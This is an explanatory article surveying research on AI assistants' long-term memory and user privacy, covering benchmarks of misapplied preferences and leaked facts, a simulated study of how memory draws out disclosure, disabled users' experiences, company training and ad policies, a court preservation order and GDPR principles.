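In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the profiles of ten invented users, each containing about 150 facts and five style preferences. The models then wrote messages for 39 formal situations, such as explaining a tax discrepancy to an official. Three people independently judged whether each preference suited each message. Bold type might suit a letter to the tax office, for example, but jokes would not. The benchmark kept only the cases where all three agreed.

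The models often applied stored preferences where they didn't fit. One greeted a bank's loan officer with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!" and another used the style of a school newsletter to write to a lawyer about a dispute. All ten models could list every preference in the profile, so forgetting wasn't the cause. Disclosing a private fact to the recipient of such a letter would be a separate problem.

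Four of the models also wrote the messages with an added instruction to use only preferences that suited the task.

| Model | Suitable preferences applied | Unsuitable preferences applied | Suitable, with the instruction | Unsuitable, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.7% | 86.5% | 84.9% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 61.2% | 84.8% | 40.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.9% | 53.0% | 84.8% | 14.0% |
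| GPT-5.2 | 87.3% | 41.0% | 86.6% | 21.5% |

Yoon and colleagues' comparison between models only weakly supports their conclusion that models that follow preferences better also over-apply them more. The four models in the table applied suitable preferences about equally often, but they applied unsuitable ones at rates ranging from 41% to 86%. Across all ten models, the correlation between the two rates is about 0.5, and it falls below 0.1 without Mistral 7B, a small model that applied the fewest preferences of both kinds.

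Better evidence comes from comparing the same model with reasoning on and off. In both model families tested this way, reasoning made the model apply more of the suitable preferences but also more of the unsuitable ones, probably because models treat a stored preference as an instruction to carry out.

The link between suitable and unsuitable uses isn't fixed, though. The added instruction cut Gemini 3 Pro's unsuitable uses by 74 percentage points and its suitable ones by only 4. Newer models have since replaced those in the table and may need less prompting. But even in the best result with the instruction, the model still applied about one in eight unsuitable preferences. A user can remove an unsuitable joke from a draft, but not if an agent sends the message without showing it to them first.

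### The same memories under headings

A profile usually reaches the model as a plain list, with a medical condition next to a taste in music. In August 2026, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues tested whether a different layout would reduce misuse (*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*). They kept the wording of every memory in PersistBench and grouped the memories under headings such as health, work and finance. One version used 11 fixed headings, another let a model add headings when none fitted, and a third divided each heading into subheadings. For comparison, the researchers tried loading only the memories that resembled the request.

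The figures are averages over seven models, with lower numbers better.

| Memory format | Let an unrelated memory influence an answer | Failed to make full use of a relevant memory |
|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 56.2% | 23.3% |
| Fixed headings | 50.5% | 24.4% |
| Headings the model can add to | 47.4% | 20.7% |
| Only memories that resemble the request | 24.4% | 71.3% |

Flexible headings reduced misuse in all seven models, by an average of 8.8 percentage points, and also helped the models use relevant memories. Subheadings reduced misuse by only 4.2 points. Loading only similar memories reduced misuse much more, but mostly because the model no longer received many of the memories it needed. The formats with headings barely reduced failures involving agreement with stored beliefs, which fell from 96.5% to about 95%.

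An instruction to ignore memories unless they were clearly necessary worked better than headings, cutting misuse of the plain list to 28.1%, but it also raised failures to use relevant memories to 31.6%. Adding flexible headings to that instruction lowered both rates slightly, to 25.4% and 30.7%.

Headings are easy to add, and some commercial assistants already sort what they remember by topic. But Hannoon and colleagues tested profiles of at most 16 memories, while a long-term user may have hundreds. They also found that headings work best when a memory clearly belongs to one subject. Many useful memories don't. For example, the fact that a user has a wheelchair matters for a hotel booking but might be filed under health.

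## How using memory makes the record grow

Memory can have an effect that outlasts the conversation. What an assistant remembers changes what it writes, which changes what the user says next, and the user's words then go into the record. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, traced this loop through many thousands of simulated conversations with an assistant whose only goal was to help.

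In one example, a user mentions changing shifts, and the assistant records this in its notes. In a later session, the assistant writes a reply that takes the shifts for granted. The user confirms this and adds a detail, which the assistant also records. For instance, if the user asked for help with sleeping, the assistant might suggest blackout curtains for the mornings after a night shift. The user might answer that curtains are a good idea, since the factory doesn't let them out until six. The assistant would then know, without having asked, that the user works in a factory and finishes the night shift at six.

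### Why people let a presupposition pass

The reply about curtains presupposes that the user works nights. Lewis (1979) observed in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* that it is hard to say something unacceptable by presupposing too much. If a remark needs a presupposition that isn't there, the presupposition "springs into existence", as long as nobody objects. Bob accepted that Alice has a sister through this same process of accommodation.

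Lewis contrasts conversation with baseball. In conversation, acting as if something were settled tends to settle it. But a batter who walks to first base after three balls has made a mistake, and he still needs a fourth.

People sometimes accommodate even what they know to be false. In an example Stalnaker discusses, Alice tells Bob that the man drinking a martini is a philosopher. Bob knows the glass contains Perrier, but he may let the mistake pass because the drink doesn't matter and correcting her would interrupt the conversation. He accepts the claim about the martini for the purposes of the conversation without believing it. An assistant that writes notes after such a conversation may record the false claim that the man was drinking a martini.

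### An experiment with 300 simulated users

Kaneko and colleagues built 300 simulated users from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. Each user had one respondent's values for 24 attributes, including age, income, occupation, marital status, citizenship, disability and health insurance. Claude Sonnet 5 played the users. Each user brought 80 requests, one per session, to an assistant running on one of four models. Sessions lasted at most ten turns, and the assistant's instructions neither encouraged nor discouraged drawing out personal information.

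After every session, the assistant's model summarized what the user had said and added the summary to the earlier ones. In the runs with memory, the assistant read these summaries during the next conversation. The model also wrote summaries in the runs without memory, but the assistant never saw them. Users brought the same requests in both cases, so the two records differ because the conversations went differently.

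Every fifth session, the same model read the whole record and tried to infer the user's 24 attributes, choosing from lists of possible values. The researchers call the result leakage:

Leak(s) = (1/N) · Σₚ Σₐ wₐ · c(p, a, s)

Leakage is the weighted share of a user's attributes that a model can correctly infer from the record, averaged over all N users. The value of c is 1 if the model correctly infers attribute a of user p from the record after session s, and 0 if it is wrong or answers "undetermined". The weights w of the 24 attributes add up to 1. Attributes that largely predict each other, such as personal and household income, get less weight, so that one revealing remark doesn't count twice. If the weights were equal, 12 right answers out of 24 would be a leakage of 50%.

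Leakage measures what someone could learn by obtaining the record, though no outsider obtains it in the experiment. Some correct answers are lucky, since a model that always answered "has health insurance" would be right about many users. The difference between the two kinds of run is therefore more informative than either figure alone. The table gives leakage after 80 sessions, first when the assistant's own model makes the inferences and then when a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, makes them.

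| Assistant's model | Own model, with memory | Own model, without | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with memory | Gemini 3.1 Pro, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 56% | 51% | 64% | 57% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 57% | 70% | 61% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 56% | 50% | 64% | 56% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 60% | 55% | 67% | 60% |
| Average | 59.3% | 53.3% | 66.3% | 58.5% |

The average difference of six points is modest, but it generally widened over the sessions, and many people have more than 80 conversations with an assistant. Most of the difference came from more accurate answers, and only a small part came from fewer "undetermined" answers.

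Memory also saved users effort. Conversations with memory were about half a turn shorter, and users typed 12% to 14% fewer words. Early on, this made some of the records less revealing. With Qwen3.8-27B, the record with memory could reveal less than the one without for about the first half of the run. After that it revealed more, even though the user had said less. Judged by word count alone, memory would have seemed good for privacy.

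The size of the effect also depends on how much the assistant reads. In a repeat of the experiment with another model, Mistral Small 4, playing the users, memory raised leakage by 8 to 11 points when the assistant read every summary, and by 3 to 6 points when it retrieved only the five summaries most similar to the user's latest message. Mem0 raised leakage by 10 points even though it updates and deletes stored facts, so revising the record did little to slow the loop.

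### How a hint becomes an exact value

To find out what made the difference, Kaneko and colleagues labeled the assistant's replies and the users' messages. They counted a reply as mentioning an attribute if it stated a value for the user, asked the user to confirm one, or included advice that suited only some values. An open question, such as where the user lives, didn't count.

| | With memory | Without memory |
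|---|---|---|
| First messages of a session that gave an exact value | 21.2% | 20.5% |
| Later messages that gave an exact value | 18.5% | 12.1% |
| Replies that carried forward a value from an earlier session | 38.1% | 0% |
| Replies that assumed a value with no basis | 7.1% | 10.9% |
| Replies with an open question about an attribute | 10.7% | 14.2% |

The users opened their conversations in much the same way whether or not the assistant had memory. They became more forthcoming only after it replied. In the first session, when there was nothing to remember, the two groups gave exact values at nearly the same rate.

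With memory, the assistant asked fewer open questions about the user and made fewer baseless assumptions, yet users revealed more. An open question about marital status lets the user choose how much to say, whereas advice that already assumes a spouse leaves them to confirm it, object or move on.

Most of the extra information made an earlier hint more precise. For example, a user might first have mentioned school runs and later, after a reply that assumed they had children, said how many. With memory, 1.5 of every 100 messages contained an exact value for an attribute the user had previously only hinted at, compared with 0.7 without memory. For attributes the user had never hinted at, the figures were 0.6 and 0.5.

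The researchers also took replies that mentioned an attribute, had a model remove only the mentions, and generated the user's next message again. That message stated or confirmed an attribute 20.3% of the time after the original reply, 16.8% after the edited reply, and 15.9% after a reply written without any memory. The mentions therefore account for about four-fifths of memory's effect on the next message.

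The record also picks up values that only the assistant brought up in a conversation. The model that wrote the summaries had instructions to leave out the assistant's assumptions, but it still recorded about one such value for every two summaries. The audit of real ChatGPT entries by Dash and colleagues would tend to miss this, because it compared entries with a user's full history, which included earlier memory entries.

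### One mention leads to another

A mention might prompt one revealing answer and have no further effect, or it might add something to the record that leads to a later mention and another answer. To find out which happens, Kaneko and colleagues continued the runs with memory for ten sessions beyond session 40 and edited the replies as they went.

They divided each user's attributes at random into three groups, keeping closely related ones together. An editing model removed every mention of the first group. For the second, it removed statements and requests for confirmation but kept presuppositions. It left mentions of the third group unchanged.

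They then worked out how large a drop to expect if each mention affected only the next message. The editing model had removed about 1.8 mentions per attribute in the first group. According to the replays, each removal should prevent about 5 first disclosures of an exact value per 1,000. The expected drop was therefore about 9 per 1,000 attributes.

| Mentions removed | First disclosures per 1,000 attributes | Drop | Predicted drop |
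|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | – | – |
| Statements and requests for confirmation | 50 | 8 | 5 |
| All | 37 | 21 | 9.2 |

Removing all the mentions cut later disclosure 2.3 times as much as predicted. In a second set of runs, where users avoided stating their attributes, the ratio was 2.0. Part of the excess could come from later messages in the same conversation, which the prediction also leaves out. But that wouldn't explain why the ratio grew from 1.6 over the first five sessions to 2.3 over all ten. One would expect this growth if each pass through the record made another more likely.

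### Correcting, refusing and staying silent

In the ordinary runs with memory, users confirmed 28% of the mentions in which the assistant assumed something, corrected 5%, declined to discuss 1% and let 66% pass.

When users correct a mistake, they put a true statement in the record in place of a false one. Someone who tells the assistant that they are divorced, not married, has disclosed their marital status. Only about 3% of replies contained a wrong value carried forward from an earlier session, and users corrected 31% of those values.

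The researchers also ran a version with guarded users, whom they told never to state any of the 24 attributes. Claude Sonnet 5 played the users and also checked each message, and the user had to rewrite any that broke the rule. These users corrected only 3% of the wrong values, since a correction would usually have revealed the right one.

Mistakes often persisted when users did not object to them. When a guarded user neither corrected a wrong value nor refused to discuss it, the summary recorded it 70% of the time, and the model inferred it again at its next attempt 53% of the time. For ordinary users, the figures were 65% and 46%.

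*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* found that proposals users ignore also affect what assistants do. Four models with the full history were 23 to 44 percentage points more likely to carry out an arrangement if the assistant had proposed it and the user had ignored it than if the assistant had never proposed it.

Guarded users refused to discuss an attribute more often when they had something sensitive to hide. After a refusal, the model's next inference leaned toward the sensitive value. The table compares users who have a sensitive value with everyone else, in sessions where the assistant mentioned the attribute.

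| Sensitive value | Refused to discuss it: users with the value / others | Correct inferences about users with the value: no refusal → refusal | Correct inferences about others: no refusal → refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No health insurance | 21% / 7% | 27% → 41% | 90% → 71% |
| Not a citizen | 24% / 5% | 23% → 39% | 94% → 80% |
| Has a disability | 18% / 6% | 29% → 38% | 86% → 74% |
| Unemployed | 15% / 6% | 24% → 31% | 91% → 83% |
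| Income in the two lowest bands | 12% / 5% | 33% → 37% | 75% → 68% |

Refusing therefore tended to reveal that uninsured users had no insurance and to make insured users look uninsured. This is an association, because Claude Sonnet 5, not the researchers, decided which users refused. It relied on its own sense of what a person would want to keep private, and real people may decide differently.

Kaneko and colleagues conclude that users can't leave the loop on their own. That holds if users can only talk to the assistant, as in the simulation. Commercial assistants often also let users open the record and delete things from it.

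### What real people did

Models that play users are imperfect stand-ins for people. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites several studies in which simulated users were too predictable and cooperative. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 such models with 451 people and found that the models gave uniformly more positive feedback. An overly agreeable simulated user might confirm the assistant's assumptions too readily, which would make the loop look stronger than it is with people.

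Kaneko and colleagues therefore ran a pilot with eight people, who each had 30 conversations with an assistant about matters in their own lives. The assistant's memory was on for five conversations, off for the next five, and so on. Participants knew that its access to earlier conversations would vary, but not when. The researchers told them not to mention any of eight attributes, such as their age, occupation or state of residence.

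By the end, the model could correctly infer three to six of the eight attributes for each person. For all eight participants, it got more attributes right for the first time in sessions with memory than in sessions without it, 31 versus 7 in total. For seven people, the model correctly inferred at least one attribute that they didn't recall stating.

When memory was on, the participants let 80% of the assistant's mentions pass and confirmed 11%. Guarded simulated users on the same schedule confirmed 2%, so the participants weren't less forthcoming than the simulated users. However, the comparison is uneven because the checks on the simulated users blocked most confirmations before the assistant could see them. With only eight participants, the results can indicate the direction of the effect but not its size.

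People also disclosed more to a chatbot with memory in a larger study of real conversations. Jo, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Long-Term Memory on Self-Disclosure*, analyzed 1,252 calls by CareCall, a South Korean chatbot that phones people who live alone to ask how they are. Only some districts had a version that remembered earlier calls. People gave details about a health problem 342 times in 576 calls with memory and 182 times in 676 calls without. In one man's third call, the chatbot asked about the insomnia he had mentioned in the first, and he said he had been taking sleeping pills for over 30 years because of trauma from an injury.

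That gap probably overstates the effect of memory. Jo and colleagues excluded 27 people from the memory group because the chatbot had never mentioned anything it remembered about them, and they could not make a matching exclusion in the other group. People who say little about their health are less likely to prompt the chatbot to do this. Stronger evidence comes from within the memory group, where each additional reference to something the chatbot remembered was associated with 7.7% more details per call.

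CareCall also differs from a general assistant in that its purpose is to ask about health. Its designers prioritized health and meals in what it remembered, and people said more about both. They gave fewer details about exercise, perhaps because each call had a limited number of turns.

Memory can also make people more cautious. *The Impact of Memorization Capability on User's Privacy Disclosure Behavior* (Yang, 2025) compared health chatbots with and without memory among 84 people. Those whose chatbot had memory were less willing to disclose private data, mainly because they saw greater risks. The two results may be compatible, since people may hold back when they stop to consider the risk but still answer when asked about their bad back. No study here followed the same people long enough to show which response is stronger over time.

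### Where to break the loop

The loop passes through the user's message, the stored summary and the assistant's reply, and Kaneko and colleagues tried to interrupt it at each point. They used one filter to reject user messages that stated an attribute, and a stricter one to also reject messages that hinted at one. They used an existing anonymization tool to rewrite either the user's messages or the summaries. Finally, they left the messages and summaries unchanged and gave the assistant an extra instruction.

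The instruction let the assistant use what the user had asked for, tried or preferred in the past. But the assistant was not to state, presuppose or ask the user to confirm any of the 24 attributes unless the user brought up that attribute in the current conversation.

Claude Sonnet 5 rated the replies from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and coherence. Helpfulness is how well a reply serves the request, judged only from the current session. Coherence is how well it fits what the user said in earlier sessions. The figures are averages for Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek V4-Flash.

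| | Leakage | Helpfulness | Coherence | Replies that mention an attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 53% | 3.1 | 3.2 | 31% |
| Memory | 58% | 4.2 | 4.5 | 54% |
| Memory, rejecting messages that state an attribute | 53% | 3.7 | 3.9 | 44% |
| Memory, rejecting messages that state or hint at one | 47% | 3.0 | 3.2 | 32% |
| Memory, anonymizing the user's messages | 49% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 35% |
| Memory, anonymizing the summaries | 51% | 4.0 | 3.5 | 39% |
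| Memory, with the instruction | 53% | 4.3 | 4.2 | 12% |

The instruction brought leakage down to the level without memory and kept about three-quarters of the gain in coherence, without reducing helpfulness. The strict filter and the anonymization tool lowered leakage further, but they removed much of what made memory useful because they withheld details the assistant could have built on. The strict filter is also unrealistic, since it uses the user's true attributes to decide what counts as a hint.

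The instruction has a drawback that these scores may understate. It covers disability, so an assistant following it shouldn't assume that a user who once mentioned a wheelchair needs an accessible hotel room. Overlooking that need wouldn't lower the helpfulness score, because the evaluator sees only the current session. It might lower the coherence score, which did fall slightly. A company could exempt disability so that hotel bookings work, but the loop could then start again for that attribute.

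The instruction also doesn't remove anything from the record. It mostly prevents the extra growth that comes from repeating the record's contents to the user. With the instruction in place, Gemini 3.1 Pro still correctly inferred 56% of the attributes from Qwen3.8-27B's records and 60% from DeepSeek V4-Flash's.

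## Who else can see or use the record

In Kaneko and colleagues' simulation, only the researchers and their models read the records. In real use, the assistant may include a remembered fact in a message it writes to someone else on the user's behalf, the company that runs the assistant may use the record to train models or choose ads, and a court may order the company to hand it over.

A search can also expose private information, since an assistant that has just read a mailbox may repeat what it found there. But a stored profile can be used in all of these ways until someone deletes it.

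### Remembered facts in the wrong message

Contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, is the view that a flow of information respects privacy when it follows the norms of the setting in which someone gave the information. It describes a flow by the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information moves, such as "in confidence" or "for this booking only".

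Sharing a fact about a user can be appropriate or violate their privacy, depending on who receives it and why. A user who mentions a wheelchair so that an assistant can book a hotel room presumably wants the hotel to know, but may not want the wheelchair mentioned in a letter to a prospective landlord. An assistant therefore can't protect privacy just by keeping a list of secrets.

In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues at Meta (2025) tested whether models can tell which remembered facts belong in a message. They invented ten users, each with about 147 remembered facts on subjects such as health, money, legal trouble and relationships. Models then wrote messages for about 46 tasks per user, with all the facts in context. In one task, a user asks a financial adviser for help with investments. The message should include the user's income but not their high blood pressure,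 and a message to their doctor should do the opposite.

The researchers had GPT-5 judge whether each fact belonged in each message from the standpoints of someone who guards their privacy closely, someone pragmatic and someone unconcerned. They scored only the pairings on which all the judgments agreed. On average, a task required 7 of the facts, while 84 were clearly inappropriate.

Each model wrote five messages per task, and the researchers calculated two measures:

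- violation rate = the share of facts that the model revealed at least once where they didn't belong
- completeness = the average share of the necessary facts that a message included

| Model | Violation rate | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
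| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

Among seven of the eight models, those that revealed less did not tend to leave out more of what a message needs. GPT-5, for example, had the second-lowest violation rate and was more complete than most. The researchers conclude that models which reveal less also tend to omit more, but only GPT-4o fits that conclusion.

GPT-5 may have had an advantage because it also judged which facts were out of place. But the scoring was lenient to all the models, since it counted a violation only if a message stated the whole fact, not if it hinted at it.

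### How small risks add up

The highest figure, 69%, doesn't mean that 69% of Qwen3 32B's messages revealed something they shouldn't have. It means that the model revealed 69% of the facts at least once over all the tasks and all five runs. If a model has a probability p of revealing a fact each time it writes a message, the probability that it does so at least once in n messages is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

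A typical fact was out of place in about 26 of a user's tasks, so five runs gave a model about 130 opportunities to reveal it. If the model had a 1% chance of revealing the fact each time, it would have a 73% chance of revealing it at least once. Real leaks are less evenly spread, but the example shows how a model that rarely reveals a fact in any one task can eventually disclose most of a profile.

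GPT-5's violation rate rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40 tasks, with one message per task. With five messages per task, it reached 25.1%. The 9.6% figure probably better reflects the experience of someone who sends the first draft, while 25.1% is more relevant to someone who often needs similar messages. The rate rises with repetition because GPT-5 revealed different facts in response to the same prompt, so a user who finds nothing wrong in one draft can't assume the next will be safe.

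The size of the record also matters. When the researchers gradually added facts that didn't belong for five of the users, while keeping the number of necessary facts constant, violations rose steadily and completeness didn't improve. The loop that Kaneko and colleagues found, in which memory leads users to reveal more, would therefore give an assistant more to disclose by mistake.

Some of the leaked details were on the right subject but weren't needed for the task. When GPT-5 wrote to a financial aid office, it included 82% of the financial facts the office needed, but over the five runs it also revealed 14% of those it should have withheld. Other leaks had little to do with the task. One message told a landlord that the user's nursing license had been suspended, and another told a loan officer how much weight the user had lost.

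Telling GPT-5 to be more careful reduced violations, but it also made the model leave out more of the necessary facts. A similar instruction worked better in Yoon and colleagues' test of stylistic preferences, perhaps because it is easier to see that a joke doesn't suit a tax office than to decide which of two dates a landlord needs. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models did better, but only up to a point. Letting a model reason before it wrote reduced violations with almost no loss of completeness.

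All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The prompt also told the models that the memories "should be considered" in composing a reply, which may have encouraged them to use too many. But the researchers took this wording from ChatGPT's memory instructions at the time, so it was a realistic test of an assistant that loads a profile into every chat.

### Training a model to hold back

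*CIMemories* leaves open whether training could succeed where instructions had failed. *It Takes Two* (2026), a May paper from researchers at the South Korean university KAIST and the company DeepAuto.ai, describes one way to do it. The method, called SELFCI, uses practice tasks that already mark each fact as one to share or one to withhold. The model first writes an explanation of each decision. It then acts as its own teacher in two versions, one of which has the explanations for sharing in its context and the other the explanations for withholding. Training adjusts the model to minimize

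λ · KL(π ‖ π_share) + (1 − λ) · KL(π ‖ π_withhold)

Here π is the model in training, π_share and π_withhold are the two teachers, and KL measures how far the model's probabilities for the next word are from a teacher's. With λ set to 0.5, the two teachers have equal weight. The model comes to favor words that are likely under both teachers, so it learns to include what the task needs and leave out the rest.

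The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and tested it on CIMemories. After 48 tasks, its violation rate was below 5%, compared with about 26% before training and 21% with an earlier method based on reinforcement learning. The untrained model's rate is far below the 69% for the much larger Qwen3 32B in the original test, so the conditions probably differed, and only the comparison before and after training is reliable.

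A model could also get a low violation rate by saying very little. But on a separate set of tasks, the trained model withheld everything it was supposed to withhold 85% of the time, up from 58%, while its score for including the necessary facts barely changed, from 66% to 64%.

The gains were smaller when the model had to act as an agent. On PrivacyLens, a test built from records of agents using tools, it still leaked sensitive information in 47% of cases, down from 57%. The researchers also checked only final responses, so they would have missed a diagnosis that an agent left out of an email but typed into a search box or passed to another program.

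### Telling the assistant and telling the company

The people with the most to gain from memory may also have the most to lose from a misplaced disclosure. Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026), in *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell AI assistants. Half first described giving an instruction, such as asking for wheelchair-accessible outings, rather than naming a diagnosis. One had never told ChatGPT the name of their condition because no task had required it.

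Memory changes the transmission principle of such a disclosure by making information that the user gave for one task available for all of them. Seven participants welcomed this because it saved them from repeatedly explaining their disability. A blind participant who was about to pay for ChatGPT said, "I don't want to keep reminding ChatGPT that I can't see." Taheri and colleagues argue that memory is an accessibility feature for people who type slowly.

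But the information also turned up where participants didn't want it. After one participant mentioned that caregivers help them in the morning, the assistant kept telling them to have a caregiver loosen the cap on their water bottle, even when no caregiver was there. Another did research for clients, and the assistant recorded that participant as working for organizations that had never employed them.

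Participants also differed over whom they thought they were telling. Six found it easier to disclose a disability to an assistant than to people, mainly because it needed the information to help and wouldn't judge them. Three thought first of the company that stores the data, and they told assistants less than they would tell a person they trusted. One of the three could be cautious because they had a sighted spouse and a paid service that describes images.

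A sample of twelve people, most of them experienced with technology, can't show how common either view is. A larger survey by the American Foundation for the Blind, which Taheri and colleagues cite, suggests that the distinction matters more widely. In that survey, 60% of respondents preferred an AI to a human for reading a sensitive document, provided that the tool didn't store the pictures or pass them on. Among disabled respondents, the share was only 17% when a technology company would receive the pictures.

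Other people may also have access through the user's account. One participant used a sibling's paid ChatGPT account, and wanted control over who could open an account more than control over what it remembered. Employers may have access to accounts used at work. Anthropic says the owners of a business account can't view an employee's individual memories, but the conversation exports that administrators can make include memory entries.

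### What companies do with what they remember

Companies may use the record for purposes other than answering the user, most commonly to train new models. OpenAI may train on both chats and remembered information from personal accounts while the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. Google trains models on chats saved to the user's account. Its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, updated in October 2026, lists chat summaries and "personalised insights" among the data the company may use to improve its services and the models behind them.

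Human reviewers read some of these chats. Google separates the chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, and deleting the originals doesn't delete the reviewed copies.

Anthropic trains on conversations if the user allows it, and may also use those it flags for safety review. According to Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, it first unlinks chats from the user's ID if the user has allowed training on them. The material includes the entire conversation but not the raw content of connected apps. Anthropic doesn't list memory entries as part of this material, but any remembered fact that Claude repeats in a reply is part of the conversation.

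Meta also trains on conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, according to Thurrott's *Meta Will Start Using Interactions With Meta AI for Ad Targeting*.

Five participants in Taheri and colleagues' study were more comfortable with a company reusing their data if it wasn't tied to their identity and served a wider purpose, such as making models less prone to stereotypes about disability. But removing the user's ID from a conversation doesn't necessarily make it anonymous, since a user's job, town and diagnosis may together identify them.

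Advertising is different because it works only if the company keeps the information linked to the user. The four companies have chosen different policies. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads on ChatGPT's Free and Go plans in the United States. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* states that if memory and ad personalization are on, ChatGPT may use memories and recent chats to select an ad. Personalized ads were not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* reports that where personalized ads haven't yet started, OpenAI will ask users to opt in first.

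OpenAI gives advertisers total views and clicks, not chats or memories. It also keeps ads away from conversations about health, mental health and politics, but it doesn't say whether a remembered health problem could influence an ad shown beside a chat about something else.

Meta (2025) announced that from December 16 it would use conversations with Meta AI to choose posts and ads in most regions. Someone who chats about hiking might see ads for boots. Meta says it doesn't use conversations about subjects such as health, religion or politics to show ads, but it doesn't say the same about posts. Users can't opt out, according to iAfrica's *Meta to Use AI Interactions for Personalized Ads Content Starting Dec 16*.

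Meta's announcement was about conversations rather than stored memories, but the two are hard to separate. Naidu (2025) points out in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* that Facebook's privacy policy covers the assistant's responses as well as the user's prompts. Meta could therefore use a response that mentions a remembered fact.

Google doesn't use Gemini chats to show ads and says it will tell users if this changes. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, effective in July 2026, repeats commitments to keep Claude free of ads and not to sell users' data. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* argues that without ads, Claude's only incentive when someone asks for a restaurant recommendation is to give a helpful answer.

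OpenAI says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers and that they help pay for free access. Even if both claims are true, advertising can still affect what the company keeps in memory. The fact that a user once asked about renovating a kitchen may be useless for answering later questions but useful for selling cabinets, so a company that sells ads has an extra reason to keep it.

### A court order to stop deleting

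A company can also lose control over what happens to the record. Google tells users in the EU and the UK that it will process their information to comply with legal demands, including enforceable government requests. A US case showed that courts can override a company's promise to delete data.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement and argued that deleted chats might contain evidence of ChatGPT reproducing its articles. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats and temporary chats within 30 days. Under the order, it had to keep them indefinitely, even though the users were not parties to the lawsuit.

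The order applied to the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and to most software developers who used OpenAI's models. It didn't apply to the Enterprise and Edu versions, or to developers with contracts under which OpenAI stored nothing.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on September 26, 2025, and the judge approved the change on October 9. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already preserved. The court separately ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

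The preservation order concerned chats, not memory as such. It would have affected even an assistant with no memory, if the company stored its conversations. So asking the user each time avoids a legal demand only if the company doesn't keep the answers. But a profile could make such a demand more revealing. Thousands of chats take time to read and interpret, whereas a profile already brings together the user's job, family and health on a page or two, along with any mistakes about them.

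Thieves can also steal a whole profile at once, and attackers can plant false memories in it that influence later answers.

### Can "may be useful later" justify keeping a fact?

European law restricts what a company may keep in the first place. Article 5 of the GDPR sets out three relevant principles:

- purpose limitation: a company must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not use it in ways that are incompatible with them;
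- data minimization: the data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what those purposes require;
- storage limitation: the company may keep the data in a form that identifies people only for as long as those purposes require.

Memory is hard to fit to these principles because an assistant usually can't tell, when it saves a fact, which later request will need it. Users can't always tell either. When Taheri and colleagues asked a participant about choosing which messages an assistant should remember, the participant said they couldn't define in advance when a fact would be relevant.

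Data minimization would rule out almost nothing if a company could define its purpose as providing an assistant that remembers the user, because almost any stored fact is necessary for a purpose that broad. In 2013, the EU's data protection authorities gave "improving users' experience" as an example of a purpose that is usually too vague without more detail, and "may be useful later" is at least as vague.

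The law allows companies to prepare for events that may never happen. The UK has kept similar rules since leaving the EU. Its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, distinguishes between keeping data for a foreseeable event and keeping it on the off chance that it will be useful. In the regulator's example, an employer may record the blood groups of workers who do dangerous jobs, in case of an accident, but probably not those of everyone else.

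By this reasoning, a company could justify remembering the restaurant where a user books a table every other Friday. It could also justify remembering that a frequent traveler uses a wheelchair, although health data needs a further legal condition, such as explicit consent. Remembering a cough that a user mentioned once is much harder to justify. The audits of ChatGPT found health details among its saved entries, few of which users had asked it to save.

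Using the same facts for ads would need a separate justification. In October 2024, in a case the privacy campaigner Max Schrems brought against Meta, the EU's highest court held that data minimization prevents a social network from targeting ads using everything it has collected about a person, without limits on time or the type of data. The ruling didn't concern AI assistants, but a profile built from years of chats raises the same problem if a company uses it to choose ads.

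Google relies on users' consent as its legal basis for Gemini's Memory feature in the EU and the UK. Under the GDPR, consent requires an active choice, so a pre-ticked box doesn't count. Since Memory is on by default in the UK, Google would have to obtain that choice at some other step. Even with valid consent, the three principles would still apply, and Google would have to be able to explain why it needs to remember a detail such as a user's cough.

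## Controls that narrow the record

Never recording a passing cough is the surest way to keep it out of a profile. A company or a user can also limit where the assistant uses an entry, keep part of it on the user's device, or delete it later. Each of these controls gives the assistant less background, and most leave more personal information in place than their names suggest.

### Chats that add nothing to memory

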